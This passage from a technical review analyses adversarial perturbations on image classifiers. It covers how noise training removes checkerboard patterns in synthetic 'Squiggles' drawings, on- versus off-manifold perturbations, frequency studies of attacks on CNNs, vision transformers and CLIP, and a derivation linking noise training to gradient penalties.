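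A focus can also stand out more without the network becoming more sensitive there. Both perturbations had the same L2 size and therefore the same energy. In the earlier example, a checkerboard of strength 0.002 covered the whole frame and a blob of strength 0.009 covered a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. If the checkerboard disappears and the attack still uses its full L2 budget by putting the freed energy into the same patch, the blob's strength rises to 0.015. The focus is then two thirds stronger, although the only change to the network is that the checkerboard no longer helps the attacker.

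The captions also don't include a scale. If the software scaled each map separately, the stronger peak would have reduced the magnification and made any faint checkerboard that remained after noise training harder to see. Kindermans and Staats judged the patterns by eye in a small set of examples. A more reliable test would use the Fourier spectrum to compare the energy at the checkerboard's frequencies across thousands of drawings.

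The caption for the noise-trained maps gives the training noise as σ = 0.8, while the main text and several other captions give 0.08. The 0.8 is almost certainly a misprint, because noise that strong on every pixel would hide a line whose greatest brightness is 1.

Noise had a different effect on the pattern when it was added to the image under attack instead of the training images. For *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph, computed a perturbation for each copy and added the perturbations together. Summing reinforces whatever the perturbations share, and a faint checkerboard-like pattern emerged. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.6, the pattern became more obvious and its period changed. Since adding noise during the attack evidently does not remove a checkerboard,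 the one in the Squiggles maps must have disappeared because of what the network learned during training.

### Is the focused perturbation on the manifold?

Kindermans and Staats checked whether the perturbation changes the drawing itself by using the drawing program to split it into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. They found that most of the perturbation's power came from the off-manifold part, even for the noise-trained network, although a perturbation concentrated on a crossing looks like a change a person might make with a pencil.

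The idea behind such a split is simple for small changes. Differentiating the drawing with respect to each parameter gives the directions in which the program can alter the image. Projecting the perturbation onto these directions gives its on-manifold part, and whatever is left over is off-manifold:

δ = δ_on + δ_off, with ‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ_on‖₂² + ‖δ_off‖₂²

The SineNet program has 1,200 parameters, but they affect the image only through the 200 coordinates of its 100 points. So at most 200 of the 3,600 possible directions at any drawing are on-manifold. A perturbation in a random direction would have about 200/3,600 of its energy in those directions, or less than 6%.

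This baseline makes the finding harder to interpret. Kindermans and Staats give no percentage, and "most of the power" could describe a perturbation with 6% of its energy on the manifold or one with 45%. The second would be far better aligned with the drawing process than chance. It is also unclear whether "power" refers to the energy or to the effect on the classifier's output. The result does show that a perturbation can be in a meaningful place on the map without being a meaningful change.

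The attack's small L2 size, 0.15, explains part of this. Suppose an attacker stays on the manifold by shifting a straight, 50-pixel stretch of line sideways by s pixels. With the brightness profile exp(−r²), the energy of the change is about 50 × 1.25 × s². Setting this equal to the attack's energy, 0.15² = 0.0225, gives a shift of roughly a fiftieth of a pixel. Such a shift can create or remove a crossing only if the curve was already on the verge of one. To fool the classifier on an ordinary drawing, an attack this small therefore has to rely almost entirely on off-manifold changes.

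Some of those changes may still make sense to a person. The program draws every point with the same width and peak brightness, so it can't fade the line only where two strands meet. An attack on the pixels can do this, and the resulting image would be off-manifold but would still weaken the evidence for a crossing. Kindermans and Staats do not describe the focused changes in enough detail to show whether this happened.

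### Other tests with a known manifold

Before Squiggles, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) created a similar dataset for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. It contained small images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions. They attacked the pixels under an L∞ limit, then searched for the image nearest to each attacked one that the generating process could make with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold of images the process could make at close to a right angle. The perturbation maps looked like random noise. Attacks on the transformation parameters instead produced slightly altered letters, and successful attacks of this kind were much harder to find.

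With the letter and font fixed, the images vary along only a handful of parameters but have 784 pixels each, so almost any random direction would be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The right angle therefore shows that the perturbations were not aligned with the letter's natural variations, but it can't show that they point off the manifold more than random directions would.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides better evidence for that with a simpler experiment, using one-step attacks on points from circles. In the version with a single off-manifold direction, 88% of the adversarial perturbations came within 10 degrees of that direction, averaged over 20 trained networks, compared with about 11% expected for random perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when all the training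 data lie in a flat subspace, a two-layer network keeps a large gradient at right angles to the subspace, and an adversarial perturbation exists in that direction. Starting training from smaller weights, or penalizing large ones, reduces this gradient.

Using off-manifold directions can also make a classifier more accurate on some data. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) uses "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary only slightly, rather than not at all. If two classes overlap in every direction of large variation, the best classifier has to rely on the small variations to tell them apart. Training converges slowly in the directions of small variation, which leaves the decision boundary too close to the data. This can't be the main reason for the weakness on Squiggles, because there the curve itself determines the label.

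*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that, for small noise, robustness to off-manifold changes and alignment of the input gradient with the manifold are the same property. Both are relative measures that compare the off-manifold part with the whole. The noise-trained ResNet-34 resisted most attacks, yet the decomposition showed that the remaining perturbations were still mostly off-manifold. A small L2 perturbation follows the gradient, so the gradient was probably mostly off-manifold too. Noise training could have made the gradient much smaller without turning it towards the manifold. The maps cannot show such a reduction, because the attack uses the same perturbation budget whatever the gradient's size.

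### Larger images and newer experiments

Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment on drawings of 120 by 120 pixels. The clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the most effective on-manifold attack lowered it only to 98.62%. Against pixel attacks, however, the network with standard training became more vulnerable. Noise training restored much of the protection, and how well it worked depends on how one measures the attack:

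| Noise-trained network | L2 size | Typical change per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 by 60 pixels | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 92.84% |
| 120 by 120 pixels | 0.15 | 0.00125 | 96.50% |
| 120 by 120 pixels | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 88.52% |

For perturbations of the same total size, larger drawings were better protected. Kindermans and Staats prefer to compare perturbations with the same change per pixel, and by that standard protection weakened as the drawings grew, with the error rate rising from about 7% to 11%. They argue that the space around the manifold grows so quickly with the size of the perturbation that covering it with noisy examples requires more and more data, and they don't expect the method to scale indefinitely.

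*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend over a wider range of resolutions, using photographs and generated images. The study shrank the same pictures to several sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels and trained a separate network for each size. It measured the mean squared change per colour value that an attack needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. For adversarially trained networks sorting vegetable seeds, this fell from 0.000667 at the smallest size to 0.0000219 at the largest, a thirtyfold drop.

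Converting these figures to total L2 size gives about 2.9 for the smallest pictures and 3.2 for the largest. The attacker needed almost the same total change for both, but could spread it over 39 times as many values in the largest. Larger pictures therefore appear more fragile than smaller ones when judged by the visibility of the change, but about as robust when judged by distance in pixel space, much as with the drawings. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested adversarial training, file compression and denoising as defences but not noise training, so it is still unclear whether noise training keeps its effect at these resolutions.

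A limited supply of data may be the more serious obstacle outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise of σ = 0.15. The network reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise, because it had largely memorised its training set. Kindermans and Staats could avoid this by generating a new drawing for every training step.

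Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also support the wider claim that standard networks behave badly away from the manifold. They started from images of pure noise and altered each one until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Part of that variety must come from the random starting images, since each search stops as soon as the network reaches that confidence. Even so, the searches show that almost any patch of noise has an image close to it that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose high-confidence regions had fewer dimensions were more robust to attack.

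Neither of these 2026 studies compares perturbation maps before and after noise training. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because it covers many perturbations of the same image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers found the shortest step across the network's decision boundary, then the shortest step at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, and the training method had a much stronger effect than the architecture or the accuracy. The researchers measured distance to the network's own boundary, since nobody can compute the true one for photographs. Because each image has dozens of nearly equivalent directions, the earlier caution about relying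 on a single map also applies to the Squiggles comparison.

One useful experiment would be to train on noise that stays on the manifold. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) presents ways to generate such noise, for example by projecting Gaussian noise onto the manifold's local directions and then following the manifold's curvature. On strongly curved manifolds, networks trained this way generalized better. The paper did not measure resistance to attack, but its method would suit the Squiggles, whose local directions are known. If noise removes the checkerboard by covering off-manifold directions, on-manifold noise should leave it in place, and noise restricted to off-manifold directions should remove it.

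## Does the same difference appear in photographs?

A similar difference appears in photographs, but the evidence is less direct than for the Squiggles drawings because nobody knows exactly which textures in a photograph are off-manifold. Researchers have instead measured which spatial frequencies a network is sensitive to, which frequencies its adversarial perturbations contain, and how quickly the changes at two pixels become unrelated as the distance between the pixels grows. Across these measurements, noise training and adversarial training make a network less sensitive to fine detail on small photographs, but the results conflict on whether adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail.

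### Adding one wave at a time

The best-known test is the Fourier heat map, which Yin and colleagues used in 2019. They add a single striped wave to a photograph and check whether the network still classifies it correctly:

X̃ = X + r · v · U_ij

Here U_ij is a wave with one spacing and one orientation, scaled to an L2 norm of 1. The number v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Yin and colleagues add each wave to many photographs and colour the point (i, j) of the map by the resulting error rate. The map is laid out like a spectrum, so its corner point shows how much a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard harms the network.

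The CIFAR-10 test used waves of size 4 and 1,000 photographs. It compared three copies of a Wide ResNet: one trained normally, one trained adversarially, and one trained with noise at a standard deviation of up to 0.1, close to the 0.08 used for the drawings. The ImageNet test used waves of size 15.7 and the whole validation set, but the map shows only the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies. It included a network trained with noise of up to 0.4 but no adversarially trained one.

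The network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effects on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues also tested random noise confined to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the 3 by 3 lowest frequencies, the network with standard training made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. Those two networks did far better than the standard one on high-frequency noise.

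The same trade-off appears with more realistic damage. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated defects, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Test photographs | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
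| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Grain has much more high-frequency content than a photograph does, and blur mostly removes fine detail. Both kinds of training made the network worse on images with fog or reduced contrast, which mainly alter the broad shading.

A heat map does not involve an attack, because the wave is the same for every photograph and is not fitted to the network. A wave of size 4 changes a typical colour value by at least 0.07, more than twice the limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, that is common in L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The map therefore measures how well a network classifies photographs when a strong, fixed pattern is added. An attacker might still find a weak pattern, fitted to the network, at a frequency where the map suggests the network is robust.

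### Matching the frequencies is not enough

Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate in fog, even if training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency damage. Yin and colleagues trained a network on photographs with "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as simulated fog, and tested it on photographs with the fog itself. Adding the noise to the training photographs lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

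The heat map showed that the training had made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but the network still became worse at handling fog. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs contain little there, but would lose most of the picture if it ignored low frequencies. A spectrum also leaves out how the waves line up, so two perturbations with identical spectra can affect a network very differently. Fog and fog noise, for example, contain the same waves at the same strengths, but the waves combine into a smooth haze in fog and at random in the noise.

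### The spectrum of the perturbations themselves

Yin and colleagues ran PGD attacks on every test photograph, kept the perturbations that fooled the network, and averaged their spectra. For the adversarially trained network, the average was concentrated at low frequencies and resembled the spectrum of a photograph. For the network with standard training, they describe the average as uniform across frequencies but also as more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are, and these descriptions seem to conflict.

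Both descriptions are correct, because the second compares the perturbation with a photograph. In the spectrum of a 32 by 32 image, the central 16 by 16 square contains a quarter of the points, so a perturbation with a uniform spectrum has three quarters of its energy outside that square. A photograph has most of its energy near the centre, so the perturbation looks rich in fine detail compared with a photograph, but not compared with Gaussian noise, which also has a uniform spectrum.

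Some other measurements compare the attacked image with the clean one at each frequency, which makes perturbations look more high-frequency than they are. Suppose a photograph has strength 100 at a low frequency and strength 1 at a high one, and a perturbation adds 1 to each. The low frequency grows by 1%, while the high one doubles. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared clean and attacked images within separate bands and found the largest differences in the finer parts of low-frequency bands. The same caution applies to their result.

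The uniform spectrum also differs from what the drawings showed. If most perturbations contained the same regular checkerboard, averaging would have preserved it as one or a few bright points. A uniform spectrum suggests irregular grain, at least for this network and these photographs.

The heat maps and the perturbation spectra also cover different networks. Yin and colleagues show perturbation spectra only for networks with standard or adversarial training. Their appendix adds more heat maps for the noise-trained network, including maps of how its inner layers respond, but no perturbation spectrum. Their work therefore supports the result from the drawings indirectly. Noise training made networks less sensitive to fine patterns in photographs, so one would expect attacks on them to use those patterns less.

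### How far the correlations reach

Another way to describe a texture is to measure how the similarity between the changes at two pixels depends on the distance between them. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, measured this for a CIFAR-10 network trained without regularization (a penalty meant to keep a network simple or smooth). They attacked every test photograph with PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. They then calculated the covariance for each pair of pixels by multiplying the two changes and averaging the product over all the photographs.

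The covariance fell off with distance much faster than it did in the photographs. In a photograph, a bright pixel usually has bright pixels for some distance around it. In the perturbations, a pixel's change was related mainly to the changes in nearby pixels. The results for PGD and FGSM were almost identical. Roth and colleagues concluded that such a network gives too much weight to local patterns and too little to the larger structure of the image.

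Covariance and spectrum contain closely related information, so this result can be compared with the uniform spectrum. In pure random noise, different pixels are uncorrelated. In broad shading, pixels are correlated even when they are far apart. The same is true of a checkerboard that covers the whole frame, except that its correlations alternate between positive and negative. Correlations that disappear within a few pixels are consistent with irregular grain, as is the uniform spectrum.

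However, one of Roth and colleagues' plots could understate a checkerboard, because it shows covariance against distance alone, rounded to the nearest whole pixel. A rounded distance of 1 includes both the four direct neighbours, which have the opposite sign in a checkerboard, and the four diagonal ones, which have the same sign, so the two groups cancel. Their full table of pixel pairs does not have this problem, and it also shows the short range.

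### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency at all?

Many early defences relied on the assumption that adversarial perturbations lie in an image's fine detail, so blurring the image or compressing it as a JPEG should remove them. Yin and colleagues argued against this in 2019. Their network with standard training was sensitive to perturbations at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who could no longer use high frequencies could easily cause errors with low ones.

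In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argued that the idea that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency came from relying too much on CIFAR-10. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD, took the derivative of the top class score with respect to the perturbation, and split it into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. On CIFAR-10, the network with standard training responded most to high frequencies, and adversarial training moved the response towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it, the response was already at low and middle frequencies before adversarial training, and adversarial training only concentrated it further.

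Maiya and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a different network (VGG-16), with an L2 attack, and after shrinking the larger photographs, so they attribute the difference to the dataset. They also trained networks on images with some frequencies removed. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Finer detail was evidently enough for a network to learn the CIFAR-10 classes but not the ImageNet classes.

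They also disputed a claim they attributed to Yin and colleagues, that training with low-frequency perturbations does not help against low-frequency perturbations. In their experiments, networks trained against attacks in one frequency band, including the lowest, resisted attacks in that band. But Yin and colleagues had found much the same thing. Training with fog noise made their network more robust to low-frequency waves and failed to help only against fog itself.

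Some of the disagreement comes from studying differently trained networks. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, reported that clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images differ mainly at low frequencies. This seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, but Huang's team made the attacked images with an adversarially trained network, and both earlier studies also found low frequencies for such networks.

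In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the same group (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) then tested the network's influence separately from the dataset's. They trained three versions of ResNet-18: one on ordinary photographs, one on photographs blurred by removing their high frequencies, and one adversarially. They then averaged the spectra of PGD perturbations over 2,000 test images. On the same dataset, the three networks' spectra clearly differed. For the network trained on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, most of the perturbation lay inside a visible central square, similar to the square of frequencies kept in its training images.

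Huang and colleagues also split each perturbation into low and high frequencies and added one part at a time to the clean image. For networks with standard training, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Image size can't explain the difference between the two CIFAR datasets, because both contain photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, though CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. They conclude that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on the dataset and the network together, and that an attack finds whichever frequencies the network is sensitive to. One would expect this from an attack that follows the gradient.

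Their CIFAR-10 results also separate two things that are easy to confuse, using low frequencies and being robust:

| Training | Clean photographs | Only the 8 by 8 lowest frequencies | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.43% | 17.93% | 0.0% |
| Photographs without high frequencies | 92.03% | 45.29% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 81.98% | 57.82% | 51.69% |

The second network relied on low frequencies, and the perturbations against it were also low-frequency, but almost every attack succeeded. A perturbation map without fine detail is therefore not evidence that a network is robust.

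The attack algorithm also affects the spectrum. L∞ attacks take the sign of the gradient, which, as Maiya and colleagues note, moves some low-frequency content to high frequencies. A smooth wave becomes a row of flat blocks with sharp edges, and about 19% of the energy of this block pattern lies at three, five or more times the original frequency. Maiya and colleagues saw the same differences between datasets with an L2 attack, which does not add these edges, so the sign operation is not the main cause of those differences. It does make L∞ perturbations look somewhat finer than the underlying gradient.

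### Low-frequency attacks on defended networks

A perturbation's spectrum shows which frequencies an unrestricted attack used, but not how well an attack limited to fewer frequencies would work. An attacker limited to one frequency band can use only the part of the gradient in that band. If the band holds a share s of the gradient's energy, a small L2 perturbation within it raises the loss by √s times as much as an unrestricted perturbation of the same size. With a share of 10%, the attacker still gets 32% of the increase, and can make up the difference with a perturbation about three times as large. Low-frequency attacks can therefore work well on a network whose unrestricted perturbations are mostly high-frequency.

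Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested such attacks on ImageNet classifiers from a 2017 competition. They restricted the attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency version they describe most fully kept 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 frequency components, about 18%. They attacked an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and the same adversarially trained network combined with each of the competition's four best defences. Those defences clean up or alter the image before classification, for instance with a trained denoiser or by random resizing.

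Low-frequency attacks were more effective than the other three kinds on every network. They did worse than an unrestricted attack on the undefended network, but much better against the four defences. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as the undefended one, and the winning defence, the denoiser, gave the adversarially trained network no extra protection against these attacks. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had mainly removed weaknesses outside the low frequencies, which made the networks look robust to ordinary attacks.

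On CIFAR-10 they found no such gap. Against an adversarially trained network, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of the images, compared with 46.4% for attacks restricted to the 16 by 16 lowest frequencies and 26.5% for the 4 by 4 lowest. They attribute this to the photographs being too small to have a rich enough spectrum. The training procedure may matter too. Maiya and colleagues later trained ImageNet networks adversarially with a different procedure and found that robustness improved across the whole spectrum, so adversarial training does not have to leave the low frequencies unprotected.

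The low-frequency perturbations, limited to 16/255 per colour value, were also visible. Maiya and colleagues, who used a limit of 4/255 in their ImageNet experiments, report that people could not see theirs. A smooth perturbation and a grainy one with the same L∞ limit may not be equally hard to see.

### Vision transformers and image-text models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The researchers attacked each image, removed everything above a certain frequency, and raised that cutoff step by step. At low cutoffs, standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same accuracy on clean and attacked images. As the cutoff rose,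 accuracy on the attacked images first increased to about 40% because the pictures became sharper, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned. For the transformers, accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low cutoffs. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

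A weakness of this test is that the filter blurs the photograph as well as the perturbation. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 classified only 18% of heavily blurred clean photographs correctly. An attack can't lower that figure by much, so a small gap at low frequencies does not prove that the low-frequency part of the perturbation is harmless. If transformers cope better with blur, that alone would make the gap appear at lower frequencies.

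Chen and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, in which they swapped frequencies between clean and attacked images without blurring them. Middle and high frequencies caused most of the errors in a standard ResNet-18, while low and middle frequencies caused most of the errors in an adversarially trained one. This supports Yin and colleagues' finding about the effect of training, but the test did not include transformers.

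For image-text models, the 2026 results at first seem to show the opposite. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with written descriptions, can classify a photograph by choosing the description that fits best. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient that an attacker would use against four vision-transformer versions of CLIP. Between 89% and 95% of the gradient's energy was at middle and high frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks with a limit of 2/255.

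The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest, because Chen and colleagues group the middle frequencies with the low ones and Nie and colleagues group them with the high ones. Nie and colleagues' low band may also be narrow. They give frequencies from 0 to 30 as an example of a low band in their attacks. If the same boundary applies to the gradient measurement, the low band contains only about 6% of the frequencies in a 224 by 224 image but roughly 10% of the gradient's energy, which is more than a uniform spectrum would put there. The 90% share in the "middle to high" band would then mostly reflect how much of the spectrum that band covers. The large difference in attack budgets is stronger evidence that fine detail matters for CLIP, because it measures the damage directly.

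*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD attacks on image-text models worked about equally well when restricted to low or to high frequencies. The attacks had a limit of 8/255 and were tested on 400 samples. The success rates and the shares of changed answers were all between 79% and 96%, and the two bands differed by less than four percentage points on either measure. With a limit this large, both attacks may be strong enough to hide a difference that Nie and colleagues saw most clearly below 4/255.

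As of 2026, the claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency fits standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 reasonably well, provided that "high" means high compared with a photograph. It is not a safe generalization about photographs, because for larger photographs and for transformers the answer depends on the dataset, the size of the attack and where the researcher draws the line between low and high. There is much stronger evidence that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moves perturbations towards lower frequencies, since several groups found this using different methods.

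## Why does noise training remove the fine-grained part?

In a noisy training image, most of the fine detail is noise, because Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies while photographs and drawings vary mainly in their broad shading. A network that responds strongly to fine detail therefore makes large random errors, and training reduces those errors by weakening the response.

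### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Take a network with one output f(x), a target value t, and the squared loss (f(x) − t)². Training adds noise ξ to the image, with an independent value of variance σ² at each pixel. If the noise is small, the output becomes approximately

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ · g + ½ ξᵀHξ

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The noise is positive as often as negative, so ξ · g averages to zero. Its square does not. Each pixel contributes σ²gᵢ², and the average loss is

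(f(x) − t)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − t) · tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives for the individual pixels. Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that training can ignore the last term. With enough data, a flexible network ends up with outputs close to the average target for each image, so f(x) − t averages to almost nothing. What remains is the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared length of the gradient. (Bishop's own formulas carry a factor of ½ because he defines the loss with one.)

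Penalties of this kind, which favour smooth functions, are called Tikhonov regularization. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also derives a penalty on first derivatives for neural networks. Jacobsen and colleagues restated the pixel-noise result in 2025.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, for which Bishop derived a slightly different penalty. With two classes, the penalty is ½σ² · y(1 − y) · ‖∇a‖², where a is the class score and y is the probability computed from it. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the network assigns each class a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when it assigns one class 99%. Small noise therefore penalizes the score's gradient about 25 times more strongly in the first case than in the second.

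### A coarse pattern and a fine one

The penalty has the simplest effect in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of patterns in the image. Let pattern i vary in the data with variance λᵢ, independently of the others, and let the correct answer be a weighted sum with true weights vᵢ. The average loss under noise is then

Σᵢ [ λᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)² + σ²wᵢ² ]

A wrong weight is costly only if its pattern varies much in the data, but the noise penalizes all weights alike. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives the best compromise:

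wᵢ = vᵢ · λᵢ / (λᵢ + σ²)

A linear model has no curvature, so this result is exact for noise of any strength. Engineers use the same factor in the Wiener filter, a standard method for removing noise from signals.

Now take one coarse pattern and one fine pattern with equal true weights, and noise with σ² = 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1:

| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the data | 1 | 0.001 |
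| Weight after standard training | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after noise training | 0.990 | 0.091 |
| Share of an L2 perturbation's energy, standard training | 50% | 50% |
| Share of an L2 perturbation's energy, noise training | 99.2% | 0.8% |

A small L2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient, which for a linear model is its list of weights, so the weights determine the energy shares. The fine weight falls to an eleventh of its value, and the fine part's energy falls much more steeply because energy is proportional to the square of the weight.

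The change would be visible in a perturbation map. Suppose the image has two neighbouring pixels, the coarse pattern brightens both, and the fine pattern brightens the first and darkens the second. After standard training, the gradient is 1.41 at the first pixel and 0 at the second, so the map would show a sharp jump between them. After noise training, the gradients are 0.76 and 0.64, so the shading would be nearly even.

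Noise training reduces accuracy on clean images very little here, because the fine pattern supplied only a thousandth of the output's variation. It also doesn't add much robustness. An L2 attack of size ε can shift the output by ε times the gradient's length, which falls only from 1.41 to 0.99, so the attack still has 70% of its former effect even though the map looks completely different.

A real image has far more fine patterns than coarse ones. With one coarse pattern and 99 fine ones, all with a true weight of 1, noise training shortens the gradient from 10 to 1.34, so an attack loses almost seven eighths of its effect. The fine patterns together still make up 45% of the gradient's energy, down from 99%, because their many small weights add up.

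### Patterns that never occur in the data

If a pattern has exactly zero variance in the clean data, changing its weight does not change the loss on any clean image, so standard training leaves the weight at its random initial value. An attacker can still exploit that weight by adding the pattern to an image. The earlier theorem that two-layer networks keep a large gradient at right angles to a flat data subspace describes the same situation in a nonlinear model.

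Noise training adds the missing correction, a penalty σ²wᵢ² that pulls the weight towards zero. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ησ². With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, the weight halves about every 350 steps.

Noise also speeds up training where the variance is small but not zero. In the example, the error in the fine weight shrinks at a rate proportional to 0.001 under standard training and to 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 under noise training, which is 11 times as fast. A network trained on clean images may therefore still have nearly random weights on its fine patterns if training stops early.

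The effect of noise also depends on its direction. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that noise confined to the manifold's local directions penalizes only the part of the gradient along the manifold, so it would leave a zero-variance weight unchanged. But ordinary Gaussian noise lies almost entirely in off-manifold directions when the manifold has few dimensions, as it does for the Squiggles.

The Squiggles have almost no variance at the finest scale. A single point drawn with the brightness profile exp(−r²) has less than a thousandth as much power at the frequency of a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard as in its broadest shading. Training on the clean drawings therefore does very little to correct a network's response to such a checkerboard, whatever caused that response.

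### From two patterns to a photograph

For photographs, the patterns can be striped waves of different spacing. As a common rule of thumb, a photograph's variance falls with the square of the spatial frequency. If the variance is 1 at one cycle per image, it is 0.01 at 10 cycles and about 0.001 at 30 cycles, the finest stripes that a 60-pixel row can hold. Noise with σ² = 0.01 then halves the weight at 10 cycles and cuts it to a tenth at 30.

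Noise training thus acts on the gradient like a blur filter, with a cutoff at the frequency where the image and the noise are equally strong. Under this rule, doubling the noise's standard deviation halves the cutoff frequency. The Fourier heat maps are consistent with this account at high frequencies, where noise training greatly reduced errors.

The heat maps also showed slightly more errors at the very lowest frequencies. The formula doesn't predict this, since it shrinks every weight, but it assumes that the patterns vary independently. When a coarse and a fine pattern carry the same information about the class, a model can use either. The coarse pattern is stronger, so it needs a smaller weight and incurs a smaller penalty. Training therefore shifts weight from the fine pattern to the coarse one, which makes the model more sensitive to changes in broad shading. This is a plausible reason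 for the extra errors, though nobody has tested it on those networks.

### What deep networks add

In a linear model, noise training would have removed the off-manifold part almost completely. Kindermans and Staats found that perturbations against the noise-trained network were still mostly off-manifold. This may be because a deep network's gradient changes from image to image, while a linear model's is the same at every image.

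The earlier attack that fades the line where two strands meet makes an off-manifold change. But brightness at that spot varies a great deal across the dataset, because some drawings have ink there and others leave it blank, so the network needs to respond to it. The pixel-by-pixel checkerboard is nearly absent from every drawing. A penalty that trades accuracy against gradient size would therefore remove the checkerboard first and keep the response around the crossing, as the maps appear to show.

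Deep networks can also become insensitive to small changes without losing information. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that is constant around each training image but still gives different images different outputs, which a shallow linear model can't do. For example, a unit that switches on only above a threshold responds to a strong texture but not to a faint one. A deep network could therefore resist small perturbations at fine scales and still use clearly visible fine detail, although training may not find such a solution.

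Bishop's derivation assumes weak noise. The Squiggles noise had an L2 size of 4.8, and a network's output can curve considerably over that distance, so σ²‖g‖² is only a rough guide to what the noise did. We can use the linear formula to explain which patterns should disappear first, but not to predict how much accuracy a deep network will keep under attack.

### The distance to the boundary

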